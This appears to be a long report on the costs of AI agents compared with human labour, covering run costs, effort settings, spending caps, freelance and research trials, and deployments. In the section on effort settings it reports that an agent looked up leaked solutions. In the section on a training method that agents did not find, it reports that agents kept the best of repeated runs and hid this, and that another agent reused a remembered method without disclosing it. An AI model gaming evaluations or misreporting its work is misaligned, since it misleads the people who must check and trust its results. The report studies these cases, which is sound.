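An agent with a vague instruction has to spend steps working out what the user wants. Smékal wrote a full description of each of the five software problems, with sections such as requirements, assumptions and examples of correct behaviour, then removed sections and compared the costs. Cutting the description to a short account of what the user needed raised the average cost by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%, but had no clear effect on the share of problems solved.

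The size of the effect is uncertain. It ranged from 13% on one problem to 115% on another, and the 90% interval for the average runs from 5% to 59%. A 95% interval just includes zero.

Most of the sections made little difference. Removing the requirements, the assumptions or the success criteria lowered the average cost slightly or not at all. Removing the concrete examples, which stated what should happen in a particular case, raised the number of steps by 7%. At the lowest thinking setting, the cheapest description for four of the five problems was the output of the failed tests. This suggests that, for the invoice job, a sentence such as "list an invoice as unpaid if it is in the ledger but has no matching payment" would be more useful than a page of general aims.

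Writing a better description takes someone's time. A typical run cost between $0.11 and $1.16 across the five problems, so a 30% saving is worth at most about 35 cents, which is less than an engineer earns in a minute. The effort makes more sense for a description that the firm will use hundreds of times.

### Less thinking and cheaper models

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they think. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

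On software problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. The agent thought more at each step and took nearly twice as many steps, averaging 28.4 instead of 14.7. Its input charges rose 3.5-fold, close to the 3.7-fold increase expected if they grew with the square of the number of steps.

Turning thinking off can raise the cost. Without thinking, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps on tasks it could solve in 5.4 steps at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much.

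Some tasks need more thinking than low effort allows. Higher settings often solved more tasks, although part of that gain came from cheating. The original software test left the published solutions in the projects' history, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked them up on 16% of problems at low effort and 75% at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77% to 59%.

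Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only when a check shows the result is wrong. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. The comparison favours this approach because it allows several attempts at a task instead of one. The approach also requires a reliable checker, so the manufacturer would need the bookkeeper to check each reconciliation before deciding whether to pay for another attempt.

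Using a cheaper model for easy steps could save more, since OpenAI charges a hundredth as much per token for GPT-6 Luna as for GPT-6 Astra. But switching models mid-run adds a cost, because one model can't use the work that the provider has cached for another. For example, a step with a 200,000-token history costs 8 cents with Fable 5.2, which can reread the history from the cache. Handing that step to Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 40 cents, even though Sonnet charges a quarter as much for new input and output, because it would have to process the whole history as new input.

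A cheaper model saves more money when it handles a separate task with its own short context, such as extracting the amount and date from one invoice. The main agent sees only the result and has to rely on it. Chen and colleagues compared whole models, and Sun and colleagues compared settings of the same model. Neither study measured how much dividing the work this way saves or how many errors it adds.

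### Spending caps

A cap stops a run at a set number of steps, tokens or dollars. Late steps are the most expensive, so stopping the 200-step run at step 100 would save 62% of its cost.

A cap can also stop runs that would have succeeded. Smékal first limited runs to 60 steps, and 112 of them reached the limit. Smékal then reran those cases with a limit of 120 steps, and 108 completed successfully. Most of the runs stopped by the lower limit had sparse descriptions, and such runs take more steps.

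That result probably overstates the danger of a cap on harder work. Kimi K3 solved four of Smékal's five problems at least 98% of the time, so nearly any run that hit the limit was likely to succeed if it continued. Bai and colleagues used 500 problems, 100 of which no model solved, so a cap there would have stopped more runs that had no chance of success. A firm can't easily tell during a run whether it is likely to succeed or has no chance.

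A trial run can help a firm choose a spending cap. Smékal found that a forecast based on one trial run, multiplied by 1.9, covered the average cost in 90% of cases. For the invoice job, with an expected bill of $2.40, that suggests a cap of at least $4.50, and preferably more because individual runs can cost more than the average. If the agent reaches the cap, the spreadsheet may be unfinished, and the manufacturer will still have to pay for the run.

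## What agents cost compared with people doing the same work

The cost ratio is the computing cost of an agent's run divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. If time horizons and the cost of a run at the horizon both triple every year, the ratio stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the best agents become less cost-competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

### Ord's estimate of cost per human hour

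In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that there was moderate evidence for the second possibility. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. This couldn't be calculated from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps adding computing until it stops helping, and sometimes goes far past that point. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plotted the horizon each of several models reached against the cost per task.

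Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a line with a slope of 1 represents a constant hourly cost. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touched the model's curve. Ord calls the point where they touch the "sweet spot". The model's hourly cost is lowest there, and beyond it each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord then marked a "saturation point" where the curve's slope had fallen to a tenth, so that spending 10% more lengthened the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

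The chart puts the cost of a software engineer at $120 an hour. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, but costs were far higher near the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, roughly a 25-fold increase for tasks less than three times as long.

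Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concluded that unsustainable growth in computing had partly driven METR's trend, and that practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind that trend.

Ord had doubts about the data. OpenAI's models looked surprisingly expensive compared with Anthropic's and xAI's, apparently because METR had estimated their costs from the price of o1, an older OpenAI model. The true costs might be several times lower, so Ord advised against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. The analysis also covered few models and fitted no trend lines. In the discussion that followed, Ord said the data were enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

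### A reply based on individual runs

Agents don't become less competitive with people just because their bills rise, since longer tasks cost more when people do them too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this objection to Ord and argues that models in 2025 mostly took on longer tasks without costing more relative to people. There were probably exceptions, such as the mathematics olympiad results, where developers found ways to use much more computing per problem.

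A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether costs were doubling faster than horizons. Another commenter linked to a detailed reply to Ord that tested this with METR's records of individual runs.

For each model, the reply used successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, and divided the estimated computing cost of each run by the cost of a person doing the same task. The median ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and the ratio did not trend upward from older to newer models.

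The reply also estimated how fast horizons would have grown under a spending cap, measuring the longest task that a model had at least a 50% chance of completing successfully within the cap. With caps between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap, although the tightest caps excluded some models. If heavy spending had produced most of the progress, the capped horizons should have grown much more slowly.

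### Why the two estimates differ

The costs on Ord's chart are spending limits, not the average amounts spent. METR ran each model once with a fixed budget, then calculated what its horizon would have been under each lower limit by counting every run that hadn't finished within that limit as a failure. A 50% horizon depends on results at many task lengths, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. A high limit lets a model finish some of those long, expensive tasks, which raises its horizon. Ord divides the limit by the horizon, as if a typical task of that length had used the full limit.

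In the reply's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a spending limit of more than $10 per task. The method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across the models, it gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon.

This criticism is correct, since a firm that authorises $10 per job doesn't spend $10 on every job. But it doesn't fully explain Ord's highest figures. When the reply applied a version of Ord's method to its own price estimates, it got $5 to $59 an hour, well below the $350 for o3 and the engineer's $120. The doubtful OpenAI prices probably account for much of that difference.

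The reply's 3% figure is approximate. METR's records gave only a total number of tokens for most runs, so the reply multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. This treats half the tokens as output and ignores the discount for cached input, but it came reasonably close on a few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost. Some of the prices were also too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost twice as much on OpenRouter as it did from Anthropic. These errors could hide a rising trend only if they differed between old and new models.

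Counting only successful runs makes agents look cheaper than they are, because a firm also pays for failed runs. Suppose a successful run costs 3% of the human cost, half of all runs fail, and a failed run costs twice as much as a successful one. Each success then costs 9% of the human cost, which is three times the original figure but still low. When the reply included failures, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and changed little for most other models. The median can also hide a few very expensive runs, which raise the mean and therefore the firm's total bill.

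The ratio understates what agents cost relative to regular employees, because METR bases its human times on people who are new to the project. If a regular employee would take half as long, the agent would cost 6% as much as the person, not 3%.

METR's David Rein similarly said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that, on the longer tasks, a run with METR's limit of about 8 million tokens was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra computing.

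On METR's tasks, the reply has better evidence than Ord because it uses measured run costs and covers more models. Ord commented on a draft but does not seem to have published an answer. The reply shows that computing was cheap relative to wages on tasks that software can score. Its ratio leaves out the cost of checking, so it doesn't show that agents are cheap to use when a person has to check the result.

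Prices also change after a model's release. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, points out that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The estimate relies on benchmarks, which may overstate what small, cheap models can do. But prices could rise if providers are now undercharging. In Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, predicted that model developers would have to raise prices once they went public.

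### Where extra spending stops paying

Ord's chart also showed that agents gain less and less from extra spending, while people keep getting more done with more hours. In a newer experiment, METR (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of task. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

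METR compared the cost of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it calls this estimate highly uncertain. The agents started from a version that already trained in under 86 seconds, and METR spent more than $10,000 on their attempts.

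The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

Even if an agent does better than a person on a $1,000 budget, a firm can't double the gain by running it twice. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run finds few that the first one missed.

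In most of these runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on the chips the agents used to test their ideas, so a cost ratio based on tokens alone leaves out most of the spending. METR thinks a better scaffold would have wasted less. The contest is also an unusually hard test, because people had already made most of the easy improvements. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and may do better.

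### The cost of a usable result

For most office work, a firm also has to pay someone to check what the agent produces. Suppose each attempt costs R to run and C to check, and succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent and the check catches every failure, the firm needs 1/p attempts on average, so

cost of a usable result = (R + C) / p.

Suppose a run of the invoice job costs $5, a bookkeeper who earns $60 an hour takes one hour to check the reconciliation, and the agent succeeds half the time. A usable reconciliation then costs $65 divided by 0.5, or $130 on average. The bookkeeper would charge $240 to do the four-hour job by hand. A single run costs about 2% as much as the bookkeeper's work, but a usable reconciliation costs 54% as much.

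| Change to the example | Cost of a usable result |
|---|---|
| None | $130 |
| Computing is free | $120 |
| The agent succeeds 80% of the time | $81 |
| The check takes half an hour | $70 |
| The check takes two hours | $250 |

Free computing saves only $10 because the check makes up 92% of the cost of each attempt. Even with free computing, the agent is cheaper than the bookkeeper only if its success rate, p, is greater than the cost of a check, C, divided by the cost of doing the job by hand. In this example, a check costs a quarter as much as doing the job by hand, so the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time.

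The formula underestimates the cost if repeated attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent always handles half of the months correctly and always fails on the other half, perhaps because some suppliers send scans it can't read. Retrying is then useless, so the firm should let the agent try once and give the failures to the bookkeeper. The average cost is $65 plus half of $240, or $185.

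This estimate is too pessimistic if the bookkeeper can repair a bad result. If a check finds that 29 of the 30 invoices are right and the other takes ten minutes to fix, the repair costs $10. The average cost is then $70, because the firm never pays for a second attempt.

Checks also miss some errors. Suppose the bookkeeper overlooks one bad reconciliation in ten, and each one overlooked costs the firm $1,000, for instance because it pays a supplier twice. At 50% success, the firm accepts 55% of attempts and spends $118 on runs and checks for each accepted result. One accepted result in eleven is wrong, which adds an average loss of $91 and brings the total to $209. At 80% success, the total is $104, because the firm needs fewer attempts and fewer errors get past the check.

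If the agent is reliable enough, checking costs more than it saves. At 99% success, an unchecked result costs $15 on average: $5 for the run, plus a 1% chance of losing $1,000. A checked result costs $67. On these assumptions, checking every result loses money once the agent succeeds more than about 93% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is that high, the firm would need 42 correct results in a row, which would take three and a half years of monthly reconciliations unless it tested the agent on old invoices.

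### Stakenborg's model of longer tasks

The cost of a usable result rises faster than the length of the task because agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) estimates how fast by combining Ord's half-life model with rough prices. An agent with a half-life of h hours needs an average of 2^(t/h) attempts at a task that takes a person t hours. Each run costs an amount roughly proportional to t, so the cost per success grows as t × 2^(t/h). A person's cost grows only as t, so beyond some task length the person is always cheaper.

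Stakenborg assumed a half-life of five hours, 80 steps for each hour of human work, $0.22 per step and a human cost of $150 an hour. The agent's computing then costs $17.60 per human hour in a single attempt. Leaving out checking, the two costs are equal when

t = h × log₂(150 / 17.60),

which is about 15 and a half hours. Halving the price of computing adds one half-life to this length, or five hours. Doubling the half-life doubles the length to 31 hours. Stakenborg therefore concludes that longer half-lives matter much more than cheaper computing.

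The first version of the model included only a small cost for checking. Ord said it intuitively explained why retrying does not make agents economical on tasks much longer than their horizons, but pointed to Hamilton's evidence of a falling hazard, under which long tasks need fewer attempts, and suggested that human checking might be the real obstacle. Stakenborg published an update that used a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7 and included the cost of checking every attempt, with each check taking 20% of the time a person would need for the task. The table compares the rounded average costs per success, with the half-life still at five hours.

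| Human time | Person | Agent, constant hazard, no checking | Agent, falling hazard, no checking | Agent, falling hazard, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $20 | $22 | $60 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $430 | $370 | $1,000 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,600 | $1,300 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,000 | $14,000 | $37,000 |

Replacing the original model's constant hazard with a falling one cuts the cost of a 40-hour task by more than 90%, so the steep growth in cost depends heavily on assuming a constant hazard. With the falling hazard, checking accounts for 63% of the total. Even if computing were free, an agent would need a 50% horizon of more than 12 hours before checking its attempts at a 40-hour task cost less than having a person do it.

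The largest figures are not forecasts of what firms will pay. The $180,000 assumes that a firm makes 256 attempts on average at a job that a person would do for $6,000. It also assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally hard, which METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 contradict. A firm that kept retrying would succeed quickly on some jobs and never on others. In practice, it would limit its losses by hiring someone after a few failures.

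The five-hour half-life is also out of date. Stakenborg expected 50% horizons to reach 40 hours in November 2027. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, which suggests that horizons on METR's tasks may have reached 40 hours a year earlier than expected. With a 40-hour horizon, the updated cost model gives about $3,800 for a 40-hour task, including checking, compared with $6,000 for a person. If the more capable AI model costs $0.50 per step instead of $0.22, the agent is still about 7% cheaper than the person.

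Those horizons come mostly from tidy software tasks. Clara Torres Latorre, commenting on the original post, expected agents to be less viable outside well-defined fields, where work is messier. Messier work is likely to raise the two costs that matter most in the model, because the agent fails more often and a person has to spend longer checking whether it succeeded.

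## Trials on paid and professional work

Much of what professionals sell, such as drawings, videos and reports, has no automatic test, because a customer has to look at it before accepting it. Several groups have given agents such work and had people judge the results.

### Freelance projects with a real fee

The broadest of these tests is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from other sources and removed those that didn't suit a standard test. The remaining projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, game development, video production and data analysis.

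Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and they checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the job. In that respect the test is easier than real freelancing, where clients often change their minds or forget to mention something.

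Three people compare each result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as what they ordered. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the work they saw in 2025 was bad, and judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

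In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones.

According to the judges' written reasons, about 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% had parts that contradicted each other. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. The few successes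 were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and simple data graphics.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about a year later, on 9 November 2026, with the announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's automation rate is 41.3%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with other recent models on the Remote Labor Index and two tests of office work, using scores from Anthropic's page for the model.

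| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | not listed |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work), checklist score | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1669 | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

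Fable 5.2 more than doubled the score of its predecessor. The table doesn't show which kinds of project account for the gain. Some of it may come from agents no longer handing in empty files or truncated videos. These faults were common in 2025, and an agent can fix them by opening its own work before it finishes. A single percentage can't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from better taste in design instead.

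A client would still reject nearly six in ten of Fable 5.2's deliverables. The automation rate is also an average over projects, so it doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same job.

### An agent's bill and a freelancer's fee

Freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour (the average fee divided by the average time), far less than the $120 to $150 an hour that Ord and Stakenborg assumed for engineers. An agent therefore has much less room to undercut the freelancers than the engineers.

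Anthropic's table gives no cost per project, so any comparison has to assume one. Suppose a client first tries Fable 5.2 on a $200 project and hires a freelancer if the result is unacceptable. With the sizes assumed earlier, a 400-step run costs $48.64. The judges took an average of 11.4 minutes to assess a deliverable, which would cost $11.40 for a client whose time is worth $60 an hour. If the agent fails 58.7% of the time, the client spends an average of $117.40 per project on freelancers. The total is about $177, or 11% less than hiring a freelancer from the start.

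With these costs, trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds on more than 30% of projects. An agent that cost the same to run but succeeded on only 21% would raise the average cost to $218. On these assumptions, Fable 5.2 is the only model in the table that would save money, unless the others cost much less to run.

However, the saving depends on a quick check. The judges could compare the agent's work with the freelancer's finished version, but a real client would not have that version and may take longer. If the check takes half an hour instead of 11 minutes, the total rises to $196 and nearly all of the saving disappears. More expensive projects can break even at a lower success rate, about 10% for a $632.60 project with the same bill and check. But bigger projects probably need longer runs, and the 2025 results suggest that agents fail on them more often.

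### Office work scored against a checklist

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The agents had to gather background and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the points on the scoring guide. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs, but the results were an improvement on an earlier test, in which models failed every task that Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over.

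Epoch's scoring guide gives partial credit, so an unpublishable article could still earn most of the points. Fable 5.1 scored 65% under this system but only 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, which grades work pass or fail. The tasks also differ, so the scoring rule explains only part of the gap.

AA-Briefcase shows that checklists can also miss differences between models' work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same checklist score, but their Elo ratings, which come from comparing one model's work with another's, are 131 points apart. On the usual Elo scale, that means Opus 5.5's work would beat Fable 5.1's about 68% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues dropped their own checklists because the checklists missed differences of this sort.

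### Two research papers

Researchers have no client's brief to satisfy and must decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. The agent worked on the question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

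One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for experiments on rented chips, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults on the rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a complete paper. The team had asked colleagues for predictions, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

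The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas sensible and close to their own first attempts, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began arguing that no good detector existed, an inference that Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

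The agents could send drafts to a reviewing model, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Similarly, in the failed multi-agent runs described earlier, the record often contained evidence of an error that no agent acted on. The reviewing model received only bad papers, so it is unclear whether it would have recommended accepting a good one.

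More computing would probably not have fixed the papers, because both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to properly test the one it chose. It found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

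The study covered only two questions, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers, which could make them harder to please. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed instead. Still, both papers clearly fell short. They exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

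### A training method that agents did not find

Epoch AI gave agents a narrower research problem, with a numerical measure of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model that had already been through its basic training. Their methods were compared with a recent one devised by human researchers, whose paper the models had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

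GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of the method that followed the task's rules achieved 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best outcome. Because results vary by chance, this makes a useless method look good. If that variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The agents knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

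Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

The two studies reached different conclusions about agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results may differ because Epoch's agents had to raise a numerical score, while those in the Kirgis study had to persuade a reviewer.

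Misleading reports make an agent's work more expensive for a buyer to check. Epoch's researchers couldn't trust the agents' reports, so they had to check each result. The Remote Labor Index judges needed 11 minutes per deliverable, but a shadow evaluation takes an expert days, which can easily cost more than the $3,000 budget for the run.

### Developers with and without AI

In most jobs, an agent works alongside a professional who writes its instructions and fixes its output. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the time this combined work takes. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers recorded the total time for each task, including time spent prompting the AI and checking its work. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence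 interval from 2% to 39%.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

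METR considers these figures too low, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

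Agents have also made working time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so the time between start and finish no longer shows how much attention the task took. Labor cost depends on that attention. If an agent works for three hours and the developer spends 20 minutes instructing and checking it, the firm pays for 20 minutes of the developer's time. The second trial's results give only total times, so they can't show how developers split their time between prompting and checking.

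Later estimates from one AI company point to much larger gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there. This conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in a November 2026 report that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

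These gains are consistent with the rejected papers, because the researchers at Anthropic do the part of the work that the agents did badly on their own. In *Technical primer* (November 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Is open-ended work falling further behind?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their evidence on open-ended tasks is the shadow evaluation, which all three helped to write.

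Showing that the gap between work with and without an automatic test is growing requires measurements of both at two dates. The shadow evaluation covers only one date. The Remote Labor Index, whose results people judge, covers several, and there the gap has been shrinking. Its automation rate rose by 23.4 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while scores on two coding benchmarks in the same Anthropic table, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, rose by 16.7 and 13.6 points. This is one pair of models, and the AA-Briefcase checklist score rose by only 4.6 points, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are improving more slowly on work without an automatic test.

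Kapoor and colleagues could reply that freelance projects aren't open-ended in their sense, because the client has already decided what to make and the brief contains everything needed to make it. The research agents had to choose what to test, decide what evidence would convince an expert and recognise when an approach had failed. If so, the rise on the Remote Labor Index shows that agents can learn to satisfy a human judge when someone else has set the goal, but it gives little evidence of whether they can set a good goal themselves.

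That narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it means "verifiable" is the wrong word for the dividing line. The agents found nothing new on Epoch's training problem, even though it had a measurable score. Agents are also improving on some tasks that depend on judgment, such as producing the test designs that METR's staff rated.

A gap clearly existed in 2026, but nobody has yet shown that it is growing. The shadow evaluations used models that are now at least a generation old, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them regularly with newer ones. A few more rounds would provide results from enough dates to tell whether the gap is growing.

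The manufacturer's reconciliation is one of the tasks better suited to an agent, because the owner knows what a correct one looks like and can describe it. Asking the agent why the firm's profits have fallen would be more like the research questions. The agent would have to decide which explanations to test and when to drop one, and the owner would have no existing answer to check the result against.

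## What companies report from agents in daily use

Company reports show which work firms actually give to agents, whereas in a trial researchers choose the work. But these reports over-represent successes, because companies choose what to disclose and use agents mainly for tasks they already do well. If a pilot fails, the firm has little reason to publish the results, and the agent produces no more usage data. Readers can therefore learn little from good results about the work that firms still keep from agents. The restrictions that firms impose on agents are more informative, because even firms with successful agents have found such restrictions necessary.

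### Short runs with a person at the end

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of 306 people who build them. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or a pilot. These systems were used in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services, and the largest had more than a million daily users.

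In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47% it took fewer than five. The forty-step invoice job would be unusually long for these systems. By the compounding formula, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, which is one reason for such limits. The interviewed teams attributed the limits to the complexity of their problems, the unpredictability of agents' plans and slow responses.

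Sixteen of the 20 teams had also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It works freely only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and it ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated system where automatic tests checked the agent's changes.

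People also do much of the checking. Only 31 respondents said how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% (23 respondents) named human review, 52% named another language model and 42% named fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used people. Some had an expert review the answers that the model judged with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

Reliability was the main obstacle. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Interviewed teams often had no test set for their own kind of work, and they saw more errors as tasks became more complex. Feedback could also arrive too late to be useful. For example, a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may be noticed only when it causes a financial loss or delays approval of a patient's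 treatment.

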